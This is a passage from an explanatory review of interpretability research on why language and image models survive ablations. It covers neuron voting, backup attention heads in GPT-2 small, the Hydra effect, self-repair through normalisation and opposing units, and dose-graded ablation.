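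The copying group passes the same three tests as the "an" group, so passing them does not show whether a group's members are redundant. The critical neuron may contribute more than the surplus, like the large unit in the modified example. It is also in the group's earliest layer, so the later members may depend on its output. Shilov and colleagues expect some groups to be chains of successive steps and others to reinforce the same signal repeatedly. They report this kind of analysis for only four of the thousands of groups they found, so it is unclear how common voting is.

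The groups also account for only a small part of what the model does. They explain at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Some of this coverage is due to chance. In a smaller version of the experiment, the real groups covered 9.9% of prompts, while groups with shuffled members covered 2.9%.

About nine in ten prompts therefore have no explanation of this kind, and the explanations for the rest are partial because they leave out the attention heads, the layers outside S and any MLP computation at earlier positions in the text. Shilov and colleagues caution that a behaviour they missed may still depend on a small group of neurons, since the search can fail at any step. A missed behaviour could instead be spread over thousands of neurons. That would be an extreme case of voting, and the method is unlikely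 to find it because it keeps five neurons per layer and discards groups larger than 128.

### Whether the contributions add up

If many neurons each contribute a share of the behaviour, changing several together should have roughly the sum of their separate effects. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this with two-step questions, such as identifying the Eiffel Tower's country and then that country's capital. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded on the first-step question, aiming in this example to make the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could measure all of them.

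Changing all 12 neurons reversed the preference in 28 of 32 cases across three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Changing 12 random neurons never did. In these 28 cases:

- the smallest subset that reversed the preference had between one and eight neurons;
- in 17 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it;
- only about 1% of neuron pairs had a joint effect that clearly differed from the sum of their separate effects.

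Larger subsets had about four-fifths of the effect that simple addition would predict. The voting account therefore fits well, with some diminishing returns.

In eight cases, one neuron was enough to redirect the answer. The copied activations came from real questions, so these neurons had this effect at values they naturally take, which the control-point experiments had not clearly shown. The evidence is limited because Yavuz chose the neurons separately for each question. He also counted a reversal when the first token of "France" scored higher than that of "Paris", which does not guarantee that the model would write "France".

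Separate subsets were more common when the original logit gap between the answers was small. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the gap was below 4, and in 4 of 13 where it was larger. The voting account predicts this, because a smaller gap takes fewer neurons to close, which leaves more to form a second subset. Yavuz treats the pattern as exploratory, having chosen the cut-off after looking at some of the results.

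Additive effects alone are weak evidence that neurons each contribute evidence for an answer. In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B about capital cities and selected 12 neurons by how much damage zeroing them caused. Zeroing all 12 reduced the gap between the right and wrong options by 27%, almost exactly the sum of the individual effects. But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons' values hardly varied between questions, so they seem to provide a constant signal that the model relies on, with no detectable information about the particular city.

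Shilov and colleagues' tests also zero the neurons, so some of their groups may provide constants of this sort. Setting aside the always-on neurons makes this less likely. It is even less likely for the "an" group, because 99.7% of the prompts on which the full group passed the tests ended in "an", and a constant that mattered everywhere would not be so specific to one word.

### Deleting neurons from image classifiers

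Earlier work on image classifiers had already found that networks often tolerate the loss of single units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats, matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is its average activity for the class that activates it most and r is its average activity for all other classes. A value of 1 means that the unit responds to a single class, and a value of 0 means that it responds equally to all of them.

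A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In a network that classified small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and Barrett concluded in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018) that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons whose activity is hard to interpret.

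Networks also differed in how many units they could spare. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As the researchers deleted units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. They then compared 200 networks with the same architecture, all trained on the same correctly labelled images. The five that performed best on new images withstood deletions better than the five that performed worst.

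Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can seriously reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

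In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units caused a drop of over 10 points in some class when removed. When Zhou and colleagues removed random combinations of units instead, the damage to individual classes was smaller, so picking the worst of 365 classes does not fully explain the large drops.

In Zhou and colleagues' results, whether any one neuron can be spared depends on what a researcher measures. The results still fit a voting account in which votes are unequal and some images have less support to spare than others. Most bedrooms that the network recognised before the deletion probably had enough other cues, but some depended on the bed. When Zhou and colleagues removed the most important units for a class one after another, accuracy on that class fell by an average of about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units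 had a negligible effect.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that studies of selectivity may disagree because they rely on ablating single units, and redundancy makes those ablations hard to interpret.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy may also extend from neurons to whole circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With only two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit and run each one with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

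Most of the 85 circuits must share parts, so they are not spare copies. Only three connections lead to the output neuron, and every circuit needs at least one of them, so at most three circuits could be completely separate from one another. Many circuits can thus reproduce a behaviour even when the network has few independent ways of producing it.

Méloux and colleagues also counted the ways of describing each circuit as a set of logic gates. The median number of these descriptions per network rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. It fell when they trained a network on several functions at once, up to about four. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that these are toy networks and that large language models may behave differently.

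Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found similar results in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalising any connection the first had used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all connections outside it set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test case.

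Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits coexist during normal operation, unlike backups that activate only after damage. But when they deleted the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give. The remaining network still contained 93% of the second circuit's connections. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the model disrupts the second circuit when the first is missing. In both cases, a circuit that can perform the task alone does not necessarily keep the model working when another fails. The search also favoured circuits whose removal hurts the model, so it was not designed to find parts the model could spare.

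Different circuits may also handle different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits on variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. When two circuits handle different inputs, neither can fully replace the other.

*Discovering Functionally Sufficient Projections with Functional Component Analysis* reports a similar result for directions in a layer's activity. A direction is a combination of neurons, and projecting onto it keeps the activity along that combination and discards the rest. In small MLPs, several projections at right angles to one another could each produce the same behaviour. The paper therefore warns against inferring that a direction is necessary just because it is sufficient.

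Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1.5, and the behaviour appears when their sum exceeds 1. Keeping either neuron alone leaves 1.5, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. But their activity lies entirely along one shared direction, in which both rise and fall together, so removing that direction reduces both activations to zero and the behaviour disappears. A behaviour that survives the loss of any one neuron may therefore still depend on a single direction. Some of Shilov and colleagues' groups may work this way, with neurons in several layers adding to the same direction in the residual stream. Ablating that direction after the last of those layers would remove all their contributions at once.

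## The view that backup components take over after damage

A behaviour can also survive the loss of a unit because other units change what they do. On this account, the undamaged network relies on a primary unit, or set of units, to produce the behaviour. Backup units contribute little while the primary works and more once it is gone.

Suppose a behaviour appears when its total support exceeds 1. A primary unit adds 1.5. A backup unit adds 0.1 while the primary works and 1.2 after a researcher removes the primary. The behaviour survives the loss of either unit but not of both. If the researcher removes the primary and clamps the backup to 0.1, its value in the undamaged network, support falls to 0.1 and the behaviour disappears. Clamping a voter to its undamaged value would make no difference, because voters add the same amount whether or not the others are working. The takeover account therefore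 differs from the voting account in that the outputs of other units change after the ablation, and the behaviour survives because of that change.

### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it does the name-completion task from the previous section. Each sentence contains one name twice and another once, such as John and Mary, and stops just before the name of the person John gives something to. The right answer, Mary, is the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was 3.56 higher on average than that of the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

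An attention head gives a weight to each earlier token and copies information mainly from the tokens with high weights. Some heads in GPT-2 small detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this signal to steer later heads away from it. Three late heads, the name movers, then give the remaining name an average weight of 0.59 and copy it to the output. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

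Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. They used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences that had the same structure but contained three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which name. The logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%.

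Wang and colleagues next measured how strongly each remaining head affected the logits while the other heads stayed fixed, and compared the results with those from the undamaged model. Some heads that had contributed little before the ablation were now the main contributors. They named eight of these heads backup name movers, selecting those that had no other known role and an effect above 2%. They describe the choice of eight as arbitrary.

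The eight backup heads work in different ways. Four behave much like the original name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the wrong name. Two of the eight cannot have changed their outputs in response to the ablation, because they are in layer 9, the same layer as the earliest name movers, and heads in the same layer run in parallel. These two may still matter more to the final answer, but only because of changes elsewhere. The other six are in layers 10 and 11 and can respond to the ablation.

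The ablation also affected two heads that normally lower the logit of the correct name. Afterwards, one lowered it less and the other began to raise it. Wang and colleagues could not explain how any of these changes happened.

Their results show how a researcher can overlook backups. A circuit that left out both the backups and the two opposing heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Judged by normal performance, nothing was missing. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, completeness, which they illustrate with two identical circuits feeding an OR gate. Either circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. But if a researcher who knows only the first circuit removes it from both the description and the model, the description predicts failure and the model still works. A complete description should match the model after any such removal:

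incompleteness for K = | F(circuit without K) − F(model without K) |,

where F is the average logit difference and K is any set of heads in the circuit. Their full circuit of 26 heads, with the backups included, did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. A search for the worst case found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Even the circuit with eight backups is therefore missing something.

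### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same pattern beyond the narrow names task and in a larger model than GPT-2 small, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They trained the model without dropout, the random disabling of units that Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing backup behaviour.

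For every layer and prompt, they measured the layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's most probable token. For the total effect, they used resampling ablation with 15 other prompts and averaged the results, because single replacements were noisy.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures agreed well only in the late layers, where few layers remain to respond.

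To find out which layers responded to an ablation, McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct effect before and after ablating one attention layer. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the favoured token's logit by much more than before, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. This growth in one attention layer's effect after another is ablated is called the Hydra effect. Several later MLP layers, which had been lowering the token's logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

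### Erasure and self-repair

Either kind of change can make a total effect smaller than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues explain this with a pair of toy functions. An input u sets a unit x to the value u, and a later unit f reads both. The output is

y = x + f(x, u).

If a researcher sets x to zero, what must f do to keep y unchanged? One possibility is erasure, where f = −x. The later unit cancels whatever x contributes, so y is always zero. The other is self-repair, where f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise. The later unit then does nothing until x departs from its normal value, at which point it supplies the whole missing amount. With u = 3, the two functions give these values:

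| Function | f before ablation | y before | f after ablation | y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In both rows, the direct effect of removing x is −3, the later unit's contribution rises by 3, and the total effect is zero. Measuring how much the later unit changes therefore can't distinguish an erasing unit from a backup. The takeover account fits only the backup, which contributes nothing in the undamaged network, whereas an erasing unit already counteracts x there.

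To measure the response across the whole dataset, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before ablation).

They then fitted a straight line relating this sum to the direct effect that the ablation had removed. The slope estimates the share of the loss that later layers restore. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. For example, if an attention layer added 2 to a logit, later layers would restore about 1.4 after its ablation, and the logit would drop by about 0.6. The slope was below 1 for every layer after layer 13, so compensation was partial on average.

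The fit was closest at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it restored, and it is weak evidence for takeover because the kind of response changes with depth. After ablations in early layers, changes in later attention layers accounted for more of the response. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers that pushed the logit down less than they had before the ablation. The 70% figure also combines larger contributions from attention layers with weaker opposition. The Hydra effect proper is therefore only one part of the self-repair in this model, and a smaller part at greater depth.

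McGrath and colleagues concede that the Hydra name does not fit perfectly. The mythical Hydra grows two heads for each one cut off and gains from each cut, but in a network sometimes only one head grows in importance, and the ablation does some damage on average. The researchers studied whole layers, so they could not tell which heads respond, what those heads detect, or whether the same heads compensate on different prompts. It is also unclear whether the compensating layer replaces only the lost contribution to the logit or also supplies information that other layers would have taken from the ablated one.

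### Why an idle backup looks irrelevant

Wang and colleagues found the backup components while testing for something else. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned the same procedure into a general search. The researcher chooses a primary set of units, S, and the method ranks every other unit by how much more damage ablating it does when S is already ablated than when S is intact.

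Let z be the list of logits the model produces, with a subscript for the units ablated. For a candidate unit u, Gong and colleagues compare

δ(u) = z(nothing ablated) − z(u ablated)

with

δ(u | S) = z(S ablated) − z(S and u ablated).

Each is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary, so they need a way to turn it into a single size. For a list of changes v and the undamaged model's probabilities p, they use

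E(v) = Σ p(i) · (v(i) − m)², where m = Σ p(i) · v(i),

averaged over the prompts. This is the variance of the changes, with probable tokens counting for more. If two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, lowering the first word's logit by 1 gives a size of 0.09. Lowering both logits by 1 gives zero, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same. The score of a unit is then the growth in its effect:

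score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u)).

A backup should have a high score. A unit scores zero if removing it has no effect in either condition or the same effect in both.

Gong and colleagues also prove that studying units one at a time in the undamaged network may not be enough. Take a model whose logits are

z = base + k · w, with k = q + (1 − q) · b.

Here w is a fixed push towards the right answer, q is 1 while the primary works and 0 once it is removed, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. A third unit, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula.

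While the primary works, q is 1 and k is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b or n has no effect. Small changes in either activation also have no effect, so gradient methods give both units zero. The backup b and the irrelevant unit n have the same activation too, so these measurements can't distinguish them. Once the primary is gone, k equals b. Ablating b then removes the whole push towards the answer, while ablating n still has no effect.

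For values of 0 and 1, this formula is the OR gate from the first section. The backup's activation stays at 1, and only its effect on the output changes. A high score therefore shows that a unit has become more important, but it doesn't show that the unit's own output has changed, which the takeover account requires. Units whose votes pass through a later threshold could also score above zero, because each vote matters more when there are fewer of them. Units whose votes only add fixed amounts to the logits would score zero.

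Two units interact if removing both has a different effect from the sum of removing each alone. Three or more units can also interact in ways that don't show up in any pair. A second proof shows that the difference between δ(u | S) and δ(u) is exactly the sum of all the interactions, of every size, that link u to the members of S. The method obtains this sum without computing each interaction separately. With three primaries and 141 candidates, it needs 283 runs through the prompts, not counting the undamaged run. Testing every candidate with every primary separately would take 567 runs and miss the interactions among three or more units.

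### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues applied the method to the names task in GPT-2 small, using Wang and colleagues' three name movers as the primary set. They used zero ablation and a single sentence pattern. On this pattern, the undamaged model gave the right name a logit margin of 2.57. The table shows how much of this margin each ablation removed.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
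|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate losses. Removing the backups caused a loss of 0.30 in the undamaged model and a further loss of 1.02 once the name movers were gone. The backups therefore had some effect before the damage, but more than three times as much afterwards.

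The researchers then tested whether their score could pick out the eight backups from the 141 remaining heads. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the undamaged model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score from the undamaged model | 0.665 |
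| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |
| Growth, after removing matched sets of wrong heads | 0.40 |

So comparing the two conditions works much better than measuring in either one alone. The top of the ranking is less accurate than one might expect from 0.941, since the first eight heads include four of the eight backups and the first twenty include six.

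The last row shows a test of whether the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers or to damage in general. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they shifted the model's output. When these sets were removed, the backups ranked slightly below the other heads on average.

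There is a risk of circularity because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and are built to copy it, but add little to its logit in the undamaged model. They found five, three of which were on the original list. The growth score recovered the five with a ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablations.

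Real backups are easier to detect in the undamaged model than the completely idle unit in the proof. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers gives a ROC-AUC of 0.93, almost as good as the growth score. Ranking them by how much they attend to the right name gives 0.96. Neither ranking requires an ablation, although the first requires knowing the name movers and the second requires knowing the task. A researcher could therefore have found the backups in this circuit without damaging the model. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only scores that treat each unit separately.

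### Whether the backups' outputs change

Gong and colleagues tested the central claim of the takeover account by measuring how much the heads added to the margin before and after removing the name movers.

| Heads | Contribution before | Contribution after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

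After the ablation, the backups' contribution roughly tripled, as the takeover account predicts. Head 6 in layer 10, for example, already attended to the right name with a weight of 0.29 in the undamaged model, but added only 0.07 to the margin. It added 0.21 once the model was damaged.

The bottom row fits less well with the idea that the eight backups do the repairing. The other heads recovered slightly more of the loss than the backups did, by moving from opposing the right name to supporting it. These heads include the two opposing heads that Wang and colleagues had seen weaken. By this measure, the known backups account for about half of what the attention heads restored.

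A head's contribution can change even when its output does not, because the normalisation before the unembedding can rescale that output. The clamp described at the start of this section tests more directly whether the output changes. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze other heads at their outputs from the undamaged model. If those outputs would not have changed anyway, freezing them has no effect. The table shows how much further the margin fell when they froze different sets of eight heads.

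| Heads frozen | Further loss of margin | Known backups in the set |
|---|---|---|
| The eight known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by growth score | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by effect after damage alone | 0.03 | 1 |
| Top eight by activity shared with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by the best attribution score | 1.36 | 0 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

Freezing the known backups made the model worse, so at least some of them change their outputs in a way that helps preserve the answer. This is the clearest evidence for takeover in GPT-2 small. The effect is moderate, at about half the rise in the backups' measured contribution. The result for random heads varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

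Freezing the sets chosen by two rival ranking methods caused the largest losses, and one of those sets contained no known backup. Heads outside the list of eight must therefore also respond to the damage in ways that affect the behaviour. Gong and colleagues conclude that the freezing test can show that a set of heads helps restore the behaviour, but not that it is the right set of backups. A head that stops suppressing the right name after the damage would also show up in this test, because freezing it would restore the suppression.

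The backups respond gradually to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which defends the rival account described in the next section, notes that earlier work on self-repair mostly located compensating units after deleting others. Gong and colleagues also used full removal in their main experiments, but they tried weaker interventions too, scaling down the name movers' outputs in steps of 25%. The average size of the backups' outputs rose almost linearly, to 4%, 8%, 11% and then 15% above normal, while random heads hardly changed. The self-repair toy function would have jumped to its full value at the first step. Since the backups' outputs grew by only 15% while their contribution to the margin tripled, the direction of what they write, or its rescaling by normalisation, probably matters more than its size.

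### Filling the gap in the circuit

Gong and colleagues also tested whether their method could repair an incomplete circuit of the kind Wang and colleagues had described. They compared how much the circuit and the full model each lost when the name movers were removed. When the circuit had no backups, the two losses differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the highest growth scores reduced the gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.50 after adding random heads. Adding the heads with the largest effects after damage reduced it to 0.18, but only one of those heads was a known backup, so a small gap doesn't show that a method has found the backups.

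Gong and colleagues then reversed the test. They removed the name movers together with the selected heads and compared the result with removing the name movers and the known backups. They describe the match as close, and the probabilities were similar, with a KL divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads. But the margins differed by 0.99 on average, which is large next to the original margin of 2.57 and not much better than the 1.24 for random heads. The growth score evidently finds heads that matter after the damage, but these heads are not interchangeable with the eight that Wang and colleagues listed.

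### Other circuits and other models

No other circuit has a comparable list of known backups, so outside this one Gong and colleagues had to define repair by freezing heads. After removing a primary set, they froze each remaining head in turn and recorded the further loss. They did this for four sets of heads with different roles, using three kinds of prompt for each, and checked whether freezing heads with high growth scores caused large losses on new prompts. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the score is a weak guide to which individual heads carry out the repair.

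Gong and colleagues also tested eight models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on a simpler task. The models read a sequence of random tokens twice and had to predict the second copy from the first. This relies on induction heads, which find where the current token appeared earlier and copy the token that followed it. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads plus the ten heads with the highest growth scores. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four plus ten random heads, from 1.9 times as much in the smallest model to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

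Random heads are a weak baseline. In three of the eight models, removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the heads chosen by the growth score. On average, removing the heads chosen by the best attribution score from the undamaged models did 6.9 times the random damage, about the same as the 6.7 times for the growth score. The induction experiment also includes no freezing. It shows that the selected heads support the task when the strongest ones are missing, but the result would be the same if those heads had been contributing all along.

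## The view that apparent backup is opposition being released

Removing a unit can also do little damage because later units were opposing it. On this account, the later units already counteract the earlier unit's signal in the undamaged network. Ablating the earlier unit weakens this opposition along with the signal, so the output falls by less than the unit had contributed. The later units seem to compensate for the damage, although they follow the same rule before and after it.

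Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the release of such opposition anti-erasure. The opposing unit acts like the erasing function from the previous section, but may cancel only part of the signal.

### Self-repair of single attention heads

Earlier studies of self-repair used narrow sets of prompts or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text from The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia language models. For each head and token, they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect.

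Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair. On average, the rest of the network restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head had supplied on others, where the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely and identified two that contribute, the final normalisation and small sets of opposing neurons.

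### How normalisation can imitate repair

The normalisation before the unembedding divides the residual stream by a factor S, proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, probably because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions. The new factor S′ is then smaller, and dividing by it enlarges everything that remains. For a head with no later attention or MLP layers to respond, Rushing and Nanda derive

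change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect.

The same formula applies to the gap between two logits. If the correct word's logit is 10 above its closest rival's, the head contributes 0.5 of this gap, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the new gap is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. The gap has shrunk by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so 38% of the loss seems to have been repaired, though no other unit has changed its output. A ratio of about 1.053 would offset the loss completely, and a higher one would widen the gap.

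Ratios above 1 are common. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after the head. On the tokens where this head mattered most, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been supporting the token.

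Across many layers and models, normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. They limited the share to between 0 and 100% on each token, because normalisation often changed the logit by more than the head's whole direct effect and the uncapped averages were meaningless. In places they also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

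### Neurons and heads that oppose earlier ones

To look for opposition inside MLP layers, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They selected the tokens where this layer repaired the most damage and found the neuron that contributed most to each repair. On most of these tokens, the neuron had lowered the right token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The layer as a whole often strongly supported the right token, so measuring only whole layers would have missed the opposition.

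A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Opposing neurons explain only part of the apparent backup. About 40% of the neurons in the last MLP layer changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron typically opposed the correct token before the ablation, so the other top repairing neurons were probably not releasing opposition.

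Attention heads can oppose earlier units in the same way. As *Every Ablation Is a Dose* recounts, McDougall and colleagues (2023) showed that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of whatever token the model is predicting, which they called copy suppression. This head is one of the two that oppose the right answer in the name-completion task.

Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit of "Mary", and the suppressing head subtracts 40% of whatever they add. The net gain is 1.8. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the head has nothing left to suppress, so the logit drops by 1.8 instead of 3. The 1.2 difference looks like backup, but it comes from the suppressing head no longer lowering the logit.

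Rushing and Nanda think copy suppression partly explains the repair in this task, but they also consider an explanation closer to real takeover. Several heads may be able to do the same job, where the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that it is done. If that head is missing, the signal is absent and a later head does the job. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers copy names on some ordinary text. These heads also began copying names in the name-completion task when the researchers gave them the version of the residual stream that the original name movers read.

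Some heads also respond to their own output. Rushing and Nanda added one GPT-2 Medium head's output back into its input. The more they added, the smaller the head's direct effect became. The reduction could come from a "job done" signal or from ordinary opposition, since both would weaken a later head in proportion to what an earlier one had written.

### Every clamp as a dose

Complete removal gives only two states to compare, so it can't show whether a later unit switches on at some point or changes steadily. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu) therefore varies the strength of the intervention, and claims that the apparent repair comes from a response already active in the undamaged network.

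The researchers tested four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, all trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether it was true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". They kept the pairs that a model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per model. They then measured the verdict margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("True", "true" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.

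In each model they identified a "core" that carries much of the verdict, consisting of one neuron in Llama and two in each of the others. Giving the core its activation from the partner statement reduced the margin, summed over both statements, by 52.7% in Llama, 53.9% in Gemma, 54.9% in Qwen and 56.6% in Mistral. This swap removes the core's signal and also supplies the opposite one. If the response is roughly linear, neutralising the core would reduce the margin by about half as much. Even after the full swap, the average margin still favoured the right answer in all four models, so the core is important but not necessary for the verdict.

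To compare interventions, Ahmad and colleagues place them on a single scale. Let a be the core neuron's activation on a prompt, a′ its activation on the partner prompt and m the midpoint between the two. Clamping the neuron to v gives the dose

λ = 2 · (m − v) / (a′ − a).

At a dose of 1, the neuron keeps its normal value. At 0, its value is midway between its values on the two prompts, so it no longer distinguishes them. At −1, it takes the value it normally has on the partner prompt. The table shows the doses for a neuron whose value is 4 on one prompt and 1 on its partner.

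| Clamp value | Dose on the prompt that reads 4 | Dose on the prompt that reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1.67 | 1.67 |

Zero ablation, in the last row, does not neutralise this neuron on either prompt. On the first prompt, it moves the neuron past its value on the partner prompt, so the neuron signals the opposite answer more strongly than the partner prompt would. On the second, it moves the neuron further from its value on the partner prompt, which strengthens the original signal. Averaging the damage over both prompts therefore mixes the effect of reversing the neuron's signal with the effect of amplifying it.

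Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the reference prompts contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but can be far from neutral for a particular pair. If a neuron's activation is 2.6 on one prompt and 2.4 on its partner, clamping it to an overall mean of 3 gives doses of 5 and −5. The doses are most extreme when the two activations are close, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

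With resampling, the dose depends on the prompt that supplies the value. A prompt with the same answer usually gives a dose near 1, which changes little, and a prompt with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1. The maze experiment fits this pattern, since resampling the cheese-tracking channels had much less effect when the other maze had its cheese in the same place.

### A fixed rule that looks like recruitment

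At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later units contributed to the verdict. They gave a later unit the activation it has on the partner prompt, calculated in a network with the same strength of intervention, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. A positive result means that the unit supports the right answer, and a negative one means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose the rule

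E(λ) = own + γ · λ.

E is the unit's contribution, and "own" is its contribution at dose 0, when the core carries no information about the answer. The slope γ measures how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through this unit. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

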